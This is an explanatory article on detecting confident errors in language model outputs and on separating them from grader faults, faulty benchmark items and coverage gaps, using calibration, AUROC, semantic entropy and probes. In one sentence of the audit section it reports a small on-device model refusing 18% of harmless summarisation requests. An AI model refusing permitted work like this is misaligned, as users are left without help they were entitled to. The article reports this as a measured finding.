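# Detecting high-confidence errors in language model outputs and separating model failures from evaluation gaps

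## What a high-confidence error is and where it can come from

A high-confidence error is a wrong answer that a language model gives with apparent confidence. On a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, these errors are useful but unreliable evidence of where a model is weak. A broken grading program or a wrong answer key can produce the same entry in the error log as a real model failure.

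One problem in PHYBench, a benchmark of physics problems up to Olympiad difficulty, asks for the tension T in a rope around three touching balls that support a fourth, where each ball weighs P. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered T = P/(3√6). The reference answer is T = √6P/18, which is what you get by multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6. PHYBench's marking program still gave the model's answer zero, because it scores a formula by how much editing would turn it into the reference formula. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the case from an audit in which physicists re-marked rejected answers, but does not report how confident the model was. If the model had given its answer 99% confidence, a log of high-confidence errors would have included this correct answer.

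### Items, graders and confidence signals

An item is one test question and its reference answer or, in programming tasks, the tests a solution must pass. A grader is the rule, program, person or other model that marks the answer right or wrong. In the rope problem, the item was sound but the grader failed.

A confidence signal is any number used to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. It may be a percentage the model states when asked, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer. These numbers can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's word probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated percentages do not, or the reverse. A claim that a model was 95% confident therefore means little unless the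 reader knows which signal produced the 95%.

An answer counts as a high-confidence error when it is wrong and its confidence lies above a threshold fixed in advance. No theory determines the threshold. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) leave the choice to the system's designer, who knows how serious a mistake would be. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents people from adjusting it after seeing the errors to get the number they want.

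Confident errors deserve a separate category because they can bypass the safeguards available for doubtful answers. A system can send a doubtful answer to a person or a stronger model, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConfidenceBench* that a wrong answer with low confidence may still be useful, whereas one with high confidence can do active harm. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, go further and propose reserving the word "hallucination", the usual name for a model's factual inventions, for errors delivered without appropriate qualification. Their definition depends on the wording of the answer, so it will not always pick out the same errors as a numerical confidence threshold.

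### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80%, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band:

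$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the total number of answers, M is the number of bands, |B_m| is the number of answers in band m, acc(B_m) is the share of those answers marked correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions, and the evaluators have decided beforehand to treat a confidence of 0.9 or more as high. Later sections continue this example.

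| Confidence (invented example) | Answers | Average confidence | Marked right | Marked wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1,500 | 0.96 | 1,380 (92%) | 120 | 0.04 |
| Below 0.9 | 500 | 0.70 | 300 (60%) | 200 | 0.10 |

The upper band holds three quarters of the answers and the lower band one quarter, so the expected calibration error is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.055. Everything that follows uses the 120 confident answers marked wrong.

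Even a perfectly calibrated model would have errors on that list. With an average confidence of 0.96, it would be expected to get 4% of its answers wrong, or 60 out of 1,500. The invented model makes twice as many errors. The calibration error measures this excess but doesn't identify which 60 answers account for it.

The formula also hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it takes absolute values. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Across 11 models and six sets of questions, they found an average stated confidence of 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard material but underconfident on some of the easy sets, which a single average would not have shown. In the invented example, confidence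 exceeds accuracy in both bands, so the overall gap between confidence (89.5%) and accuracy (84%) equals the calibration error.

The result also depends on where the bands begin and end. Gaps of opposite sign within a band cancel, so splitting the example's two bands further could raise the 0.055 but never lower it. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that, where accuracy is high, a model that reports uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively good score. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.97 has a calibration error of only 0.02, but every mistake it makes is a high-confidence error.

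That model lacks discrimination, the ability of a signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that would win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

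In the invented example, using only the two bands and tossing a coin when both answers fall in the same band, the bet wins about 72% of the time. The right answer is in the upper band and the wrong one in the lower in about 51% of draws. The two share a band in another 42%, and a coin toss wins the bet in half of those. The resulting 0.72 is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found when they reviewed published results on realistic factual questions.

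A confidence signal can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. A signal that gives 0.6 to every answer of a model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Yona and colleagues note, but has no discriminating power. A signal that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.0, but its values are meaningless as probabilities. Both properties matter for finding confident errors, because calibration gives the number of errors to expect above the confidence threshold and discrimination determines how well the signal can keep errors below it.

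Both measures use the grader's mark without checking it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the measures require only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each answer. When that judgment is wrong, the error carries over into the calibration figure.

### Where a logged error can come from

Ansari and colleagues distinguish three sources. In a model error, the item is well posed and its reference answer is correct, but the model's answer is wrong. Fabricating court decisions in reply to a clear legal question is an example. In a grader error, the item and reference answer are also sound, but the grader rejects a correct answer from the model, as in the rope problem. Graders that match formulas by rule are prone to this because the same quantity can be written correctly in many ways.

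A benchmark error is a defect in the test item itself. The reference answer may be wrong, the conditions may contradict each other, the wording may allow several readings, or the item may omit an assumption that readers need and cannot infer. In programming tasks, the defect may be a faulty test. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong reference answer in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions. A medical item gave the symptoms of complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that drives most eye movements, and asked where the damage was. The reference answer was the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. Expert reviewers corrected it to the midbrain, where that nerve has its nucleus. Before the correction, a model that gave the right answer, probably with high confidence, would have been marked wrong.

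A model's answer can still be wrong when the benchmark item contains an error. For example, the answer key and the model may give different wrong answers. Adjudication, the review that assigns a logged error to the model, the grader or the item, therefore has to assess the model's answer and the item separately.

Adjudication covers only logged errors, so it misses two kinds of failure. One is the false pass, a wrong answer that the evaluation marked right. In the invented example, any false passes are among the 1,380 confident answers that nobody has a reason to reopen. The other comes from a coverage gap, which is a kind of input that matters in use but has too few items in the evaluation to show a weakness. If users regularly ask a type of question that is missing from the 2,000 items, the model can fail every time without any change in the score. The term "evaluation gaps" covers grader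 errors, benchmark errors and coverage gaps.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) puts the point about coverage into a formula. Give each of n items a difficulty z between 0 and 1, and let s(z) be the model's expected performance at that difficulty. The benchmark score is then

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(z_i)$$

If a benchmark has no items at some level of difficulty, the model's performance at that level does not affect the sum. The paper examines 25 benchmarks in seven domains and finds that large gaps of this sort are widespread. Adding three items per benchmark cut the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

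Gaps in subject matter are harder to find because someone must first list the subjects. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The method splits this activity into tens of thousands of labelled features, called concepts, and measures how strongly the questions in ten common benchmarks activate each one. English football was among the best-covered concepts. About 1% of concepts (314) were missing altogether, including legal ones and some about how an AI system should treat its own instructions. The method cannot detect a gap in a concept that the model's features do not represent. Most concepts are also irrelevant to most benchmarks, so a missing concept is a coverage gap only if people will use the model for it.

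### Known and unknown unknowns

Researchers were studying confident errors well before today's language models existed. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost that led to a 2015 journal article, borrowed two terms from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. It calls the errors a model makes with low confidence "known unknowns" and those it makes with high confidence "unknown unknowns".

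Their example was a program that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. The operators seldom learn whether the program classified a page correctly, so they must pay people to check a selection. The common practice was to check the pages on which the program was least certain. This finds errors efficiently, but Attenberg and colleagues objected that it misses the dangerous ones, which are on pages where the program is confident. The invented evaluation has the same problem. A reviewer who reads the 500 least confident answers finds 200 errors, or two in every five answers, but sees none of the 120 confident answers marked wrong. Only about one in twelve confident answers is marked wrong, so a reviewer who wants to find the most errors per hour has good reason to skip them.

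Random checking is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that a program correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that a checker would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the program had labeled harmless, and would also find around 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful.

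Running the model again may not reveal an error, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer across many samples. This is called a self-consistent error. If agreement among samples is the measure of confidence, such an error receives the highest possible score.

There is reason to think that many unknown unknowns do not occur at random, which matters because random ones would be almost impossible to find. Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the training pictures perfectly, so the program may learn only colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. White dogs form a slice, a describable subset of inputs on which one can compare error rates. The reliance on colour is a failure mode, a recurring pattern of errors that share a mechanism. The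 example is a thought experiment, but the search methods in a later section depend on its underlying assumption that errors caused by skewed training data cluster together.

This older work also assumed that true labels were reliable, which does not carry over to benchmarks. Attenberg and colleagues supposed, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute the truth about a case once it was known. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave their method an oracle that returns the true label on request. A benchmark's error log instead depends on an answer key and a grader, either of which may be wrong.

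### What a wrong attribution costs

Blaming the model for an evaluation fault first distorts the measurement of its accuracy and calibration. If a review of the 120 confident errors in the invented example found that 60 were correct answers, accuracy in the upper band would rise from 92% to 96% and the calibration gap there would vanish. If more than 60 were correct, the model would be underconfident in that band.

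Shifts of this size do occur. When Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 45 to 36 on the full set, measured on a scale of 0 to 100 with a smoothed variant of the formula above. On the items whose question or answer they had revised, it fell from 63 to 28. The full-set figure is the better guide to how far off a published score might be, because the revised items all had something wrong with them. Even so, a good part of the apparent overconfidence came from the benchmark.

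If developers act on the log, they may spend weeks repairing a weakness that does not exist. Worse, if the faulty marks are used in training, they penalise correct reasoning and reward any answer that matches the faulty key, a risk that Ansari and colleagues raise in their conclusion.

The opposite mistake is to blame the evaluation for a model's failure. A team that expects a few per cent of a benchmark's answers to be wrong can dismiss the model's last few per cent of failures as noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that label errors had been hiding real failures this way. After they revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous items, the leading models of the time still failed on some elementary-school word problems. The failures included previously unidentified patterns.

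## Measuring how confident the model was

Using a different confidence signal would have changed which answers were on the list of 120 confident errors in the invented evaluation. Common signals range from a number the model writes when asked to a measurement of its internal activity. They require different kinds of access to the model and miss different errors.

### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to collect is a percentage that the model writes next to its answer. It adds only a few words of output and works through any text interface. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models to give a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer to a four-option question, telling them that 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a random guess. They scored a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random guess at 25%. Leaving such replies out would have made the models that refuse hard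 questions most often look better than they should.

They compared 15 models on 200 unpublished questions using the Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\bar{B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the stated probability for answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Guessing at random and reporting 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. It was right 55% of the time, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

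The paper also concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weaker, because the top two models' accuracies were equal to three decimal places and their expected calibration errors (0.069 and 0.086) differed by about as much as those from repeated runs of a single model.

A model's own percentage can be wrong. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the percentage is simply more generated text, and that a model learns from its training data how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. The percentage also seems to depend on whose answer the model is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as a user's. Some wrong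 answers were rated near zero as the user's and up to 60% as the model's own.

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence is useless for identifying which answers are wrong. In July 2026, Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and sexes of their writers (*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, 2026). The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, which most of the models often attributed to an adult. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% confidence and was right 63% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy at 67% confidence. For five of the six models, confidence either had no correlation with correctness or was higher on wrong answers. The three texts were chosen because they mislead, so the results can't show how common this is,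 only that it happens in recent models.

Calibration figures depend on the choice of questions. On the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), last updated in August 2025, calibration errors based on stated confidence ranged from 34 to 89 points. Part of that error came from faulty questions, as the previous section described. Another part probably came from the admission rule, since human reviewers considered a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Selecting questions that models get wrong raises measured overconfidence even if every question is sound.

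For models released in late 2026, the available figures measure abstention instead of stated confidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and computes a net score that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. It doesn't ask for a probability, so none of its figures is a calibration error. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, that share was 4%. A model can lower this share by declining more often, but it may then also decline questions it would have answered correctly. Anthropic describes the same trade-off between two of its models, with Mythos 5.1 abstaining less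 often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and giving both more right and more wrong answers.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this is the only confidence signal that nobody has to elicit or interpret. It requires no computation beyond generating the answer, but the evaluator needs an interface that returns the probabilities, and many commercial ones do not.

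The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68, and a longer answer with the same certainty per token would score lower. The usual correction is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.88 here. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't account for facts that can be put in many ways. The probability then spreads across the wordings, so a low value may only mean that the model had several good phrases to choose from.

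Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, studied whether output probabilities can be made to match correctness. Where the model must pick from a fixed list of labels, they divide the probability of the chosen label by the total for all the labels on the list. For open questions they let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

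$$\hat{c}=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

This requires one more token. Across five open models and seven tasks, the average AUROC per model was between 0.75 and 0.81, so the signal ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well. The confidence values were poorly calibrated, with average errors between 0.11 and 0.26, because most were close to zero or one. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, the last training stage of most current models, which shifts probability towards outputs that earned a reward. Further supervised training reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034.

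In one of their experiments, Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions and looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Because its confidence values were so extreme, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%. About 69% of the answers therefore had a confidence of 0.9 or more, but the model was right on only 54% of the questions without documents. Even if all the right answers were in the confident group, at least 15% of all answers were high-confidence errors. After the supervised training, the same change in threshold increased the share of lookups from 2% to 84%.

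A cheaper repair is to recalibrate the scores on labelled questions that the evaluator has kept apart for the purpose. The standard method, temperature scaling, fits a single number T and applies it to every score:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}},\qquad z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5. In the invented evaluation, suppose every answer in the upper band had that band's average confidence of 0.96. A T of 1.3 would lower it to 0.92, the observed accuracy. The lower band would need a T of about 2.1 to go from 0.70 to 0.60, so no single temperature would correct both bands.

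This kind of scaling also doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same and the 120 errors remain mixed in with the same right answers. Errors in the labels also carry over into the recalibrated scores. If the grader rejects correct answers, recalibration will lower the system's confidence in them.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A third signal is how often the model gives the same final answer when asked the same question several times with random sampling switched on. Measuring this requires access only to the model's text output, but it multiplies the compute used for generation by the number of samples. Counting matching answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters, but when they are sentences, someone has to decide which ones agree.

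Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, does this in three steps. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. Two answers go into the same group if, given the question, each one implies the other. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in their main experiments, judged whether they did. If p_i is the share of group i, then

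$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The full version calculates p_i by adding up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version uses the fraction of samples in each group instead, so it doesn't need access to token probabilities. It worked about as well in the reported tests.

Suppose one of the 2,000 invented questions asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers it ten times in ten different wordings.

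| Meaning (invented example) | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The largest value possible with ten samples is ln 10, or 2.303, which occurs when all ten answers differ in meaning. Dividing by this maximum, as *HalluScan* (2026) does, gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing exact wordings would have given the maximum, even though six of the ten answers agree in meaning.

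Grouping can also be too fine. If two of the six correct answers say "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" and the grouping model puts them in a separate group, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28 even though the answers disagree no more than before. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from those that gave 1 October 1998, and so classed a consistent model as uncertain.

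Semantic entropy also misses self-consistent errors. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero even though that answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, and say that they do not aim to catch self-consistent errors. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The next section covers errors that survive repeated sampling.

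Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true after showing it alternatives reached 0.698. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and are long out of date. How much of the advantage remains with a current model depends on how many of its errors are arbitrary.

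Long answers need more preparation. The same researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Scoring individual claims this way worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each one was likely to be true.

Later papers criticise the measure itself. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that the sequence probabilities used in the full version can shift a lot after small changes to the model. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes an alternative, arguing that entropy fails in some scenarios. One weakness is visible in the formula, where the shares always add up to one. If every sample falls into a single group, the entropy is therefore zero, however low a probability the model gave each answer.

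### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Repeated sampling matters most when the signals that need less compute fail. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) document a case where all of those signals failed. They audited Apple's on-device model, which has about three billion parameters and is available to app developers. Its interface doesn't expose token probabilities, and apps typically show its output to users without a server checking it first.

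On factual questions, Apple's model stated an average confidence of 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. It gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 68% of the questions. Three other small models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B, made fewer such errors, but their stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. Uninformative stated confidence thus seems to be common among models of this size. The models differed more on 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a thing that does not exist. Apple's model confidently made up an answer to 69% of these, compared with 26% for Gemma and less for the other two. Yet it also refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, while the others refused none.

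The grading may exaggerate the factual error rate. Pandey and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched the reference after minor normalisation, which can reject correct answers that are worded differently. Such grading errors would also pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

They next tested whether a user could spot the errors by reading the answers. They extracted 15 features visible to a user, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, from 3,019 confident answers, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. A classifier using all 15 features separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57. They describe the errors as harder to detect than those of any comparison model, although their figure for Gemma is slightly lower, at 0.54.

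Measuring confidence from five sampled answers worked better than using any signal from a single answer. The table gives the AUROC on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Ratio of hedging to checking phrases | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Hedging ratio and stated confidence combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
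| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Pandey and colleagues used the agreement signal in a wrapper, software that draws five samples from the model and abstains when they disagree too much. On 76 questions with false premises, the wrapper cut the rate of confident fabrication from 75% to 3%. This drop alone is weak evidence for the method, because abstaining was the right response to every question, and a wrapper that always abstained would have cut the rate to 0%.

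On 103 ordinary factual questions, the model alone gave 44 right and 59 wrong answers. With the wrapper, it answered only 29 questions (28%), 24 of them correctly, which raised accuracy among the answers given from 43% to 83%. The user sees 54 fewer errors but also 20 fewer correct answers, and every question takes five times as much generation, which drains the battery and slows the response. A looser threshold would withhold fewer answers and let more errors through, but the paper reports these results at only one setting.

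These results come from one small model accessed through one vendor's interface, so they don't apply to larger models, whose stated confidence can separate correct answers from wrong ones much better. Pandey and colleagues also did not record which version of the operating system or the model they tested, and an update may have changed the model's behaviour since. Their comparison of signals is easy to repeat on any model that accepts text.

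### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the answer from those numbers. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of examples, but running it afterwards takes almost no compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from the hidden states without sampling multiple answers.

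A probe can also learn directly from answers marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained one as a comparison for their own method. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when the questions came from a different dataset than its training examples. This is a weakness when looking for unknown unknowns, which may well lie in kinds of input that the training examples left out.

More recent work has looked for the model's own evaluation of its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) note that when a model always picks the most probable token, the token probabilities favour the answer it gave and can't point to a different one, but a separate evaluation of the finished answer could.

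Researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. They also recorded the model's hidden state at the line break immediately after its first answer. Later text cannot affect a token's hidden state, so this one could not reflect the request to check the answer.

A probe on that hidden state predicted whether the model would go on to call its answer wrong, with an AUROC of 0.986. The best prediction from outward signals reached 0.908, even when it used whether the answer was right along with token probability and stated confidence. Among wrong answers only, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715. The hidden state also appears to contribute to the judgment. When the researchers scrambled the answer, the model lost almost all its ability to detect errors, and restoring the original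 hidden state at this one position brought back about 74% of it. The main results held in a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and on a second task.

These figures are easy to misread because the probe predicts the model's verdict on its answer, and that verdict is often wrong. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so even a perfect forecast of the verdict would miss about two errors in three. Used as a confidence signal, the yes-or-no verdict would have an AUROC of only about 0.65, compared with 0.74 for the same model's stated confidence and 0.76 for its token probabilities. The probe's graded score may hold more information than the verdict. One result hints at this: among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance. The work shows that the model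 holds more information about its answers than it reports, but leaves open how many of the errors it approves could be caught using that information.

### Choosing a signal and a threshold

An evaluator with only a text interface can use stated confidence or agreement among samples. One who runs an open model can also use the "Yes" probability, which requires generating one extra token. Before relying on any of these signals, the evaluator should compute both its calibration error and its AUROC on labelled questions separate from the evaluation. Recalibration can reduce a high calibration error, but it can't fix an AUROC near 0.5, so in that case the evaluator needs a different signal.

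The check needs enough questions to distinguish a real gap from chance. With 1,500 answers and an accuracy of 92%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the invented model's four-point gap is real. With 100 answers, the margin is more than five points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

The evaluator should set the confidence signal, exact prompt, number of samples and threshold before looking at any errors. For example, with five samples, agreement can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a threshold of 0.9 requires all five to match, while with ten samples, nine matches are enough. To compare two signals fairly, the evaluator can take the same number of top-ranked answers from each, such as the 1,500 most confident, and count the errors in each group.

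Where the threshold should lie depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let p be the calibrated probability that an answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer that reaches the user and R the cost of a review that would catch it. Releasing the answer unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. A review is worth its price when that exceeds R, which gives the threshold

$$p^{*}=1-\frac{R}{W}$$

Answers with confidence below p* go to review, and the rest go out unchecked. If a review costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $50, p* is 0.9, the threshold used in the invented evaluation. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, each review prevents less loss on average, and the threshold drops to 0.875. The formula assumes calibrated confidence scores, so an overconfident model's scores need recalibrating first, or too many doubtful answers will skip review.

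With the invented figures, reviewing the 500 less confident answers costs $2,500 and saves $10,000 by preventing 200 errors. Reviewing the 1,500 confident ones would cost $7,500 and save only $6,000 by preventing 120 errors. If a wrong answer cost $500 instead, as it might in a medical or legal setting, the threshold would rise to 0.99 and preventing the same 120 errors would save $60,000. Reviewing all the confident answers would then be worthwhile, even if half of the 120 turned out to be faults of the evaluation.

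## Finding and recording errors among confident answers

Confident errors are easy to list with an answer key, and the key for the invented evaluation produced the list of 120. It does not reveal any false passes among the other 1,380 confident answers, and there is no key for the answers the model gives once people start using it. To find errors in either group, someone has to choose which confident answers to check. The model's confidence is a poor guide for this because all of these answers scored above the threshold.

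### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling the model again exposes many wrong answers, because they change from one sample to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that stay the same. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 15 more answers with moderate randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent, and they called all other errors inconsistent.

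Among nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024 and the questions had short factual answers, so the trend may not hold for current models or longer tasks.

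The researchers then tested four detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one in which all the errors were inconsistent and one in which they were all self-consistent. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
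|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors have entropy at or near zero, so any correct answer that varies a little between samples gets a higher uncertainty score than these errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

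For the last row, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Adding the second probe helped more when the probes had been trained on a different set of questions, raising the average from 0.75 to 0.83. Part of the gain probably comes from using a more knowledgeable model. On Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, two second models with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 and 0.845, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879.

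Later estimates of how common these errors are vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counted wrong answers whose samples all had the same meaning, even if the wording differed. These ranged from 39% of wrong answers on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Token probabilities helped somewhat with these errors, showing more uncertainty for the typical wrong answer than for the typical right one on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the errors looked more certain than the median right answer.

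One possible explanation, from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), is that a model that is guessing tends to change its answer when the prompt changes, but a model that learned a falsehood or common misconception in training will repeat it. Measuring uncertainty cannot expose these learned errors, so the paper recommends checking answers against outside sources or filtering the training data. Consistency may even be a warning sign. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes confirmed by clinicians, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

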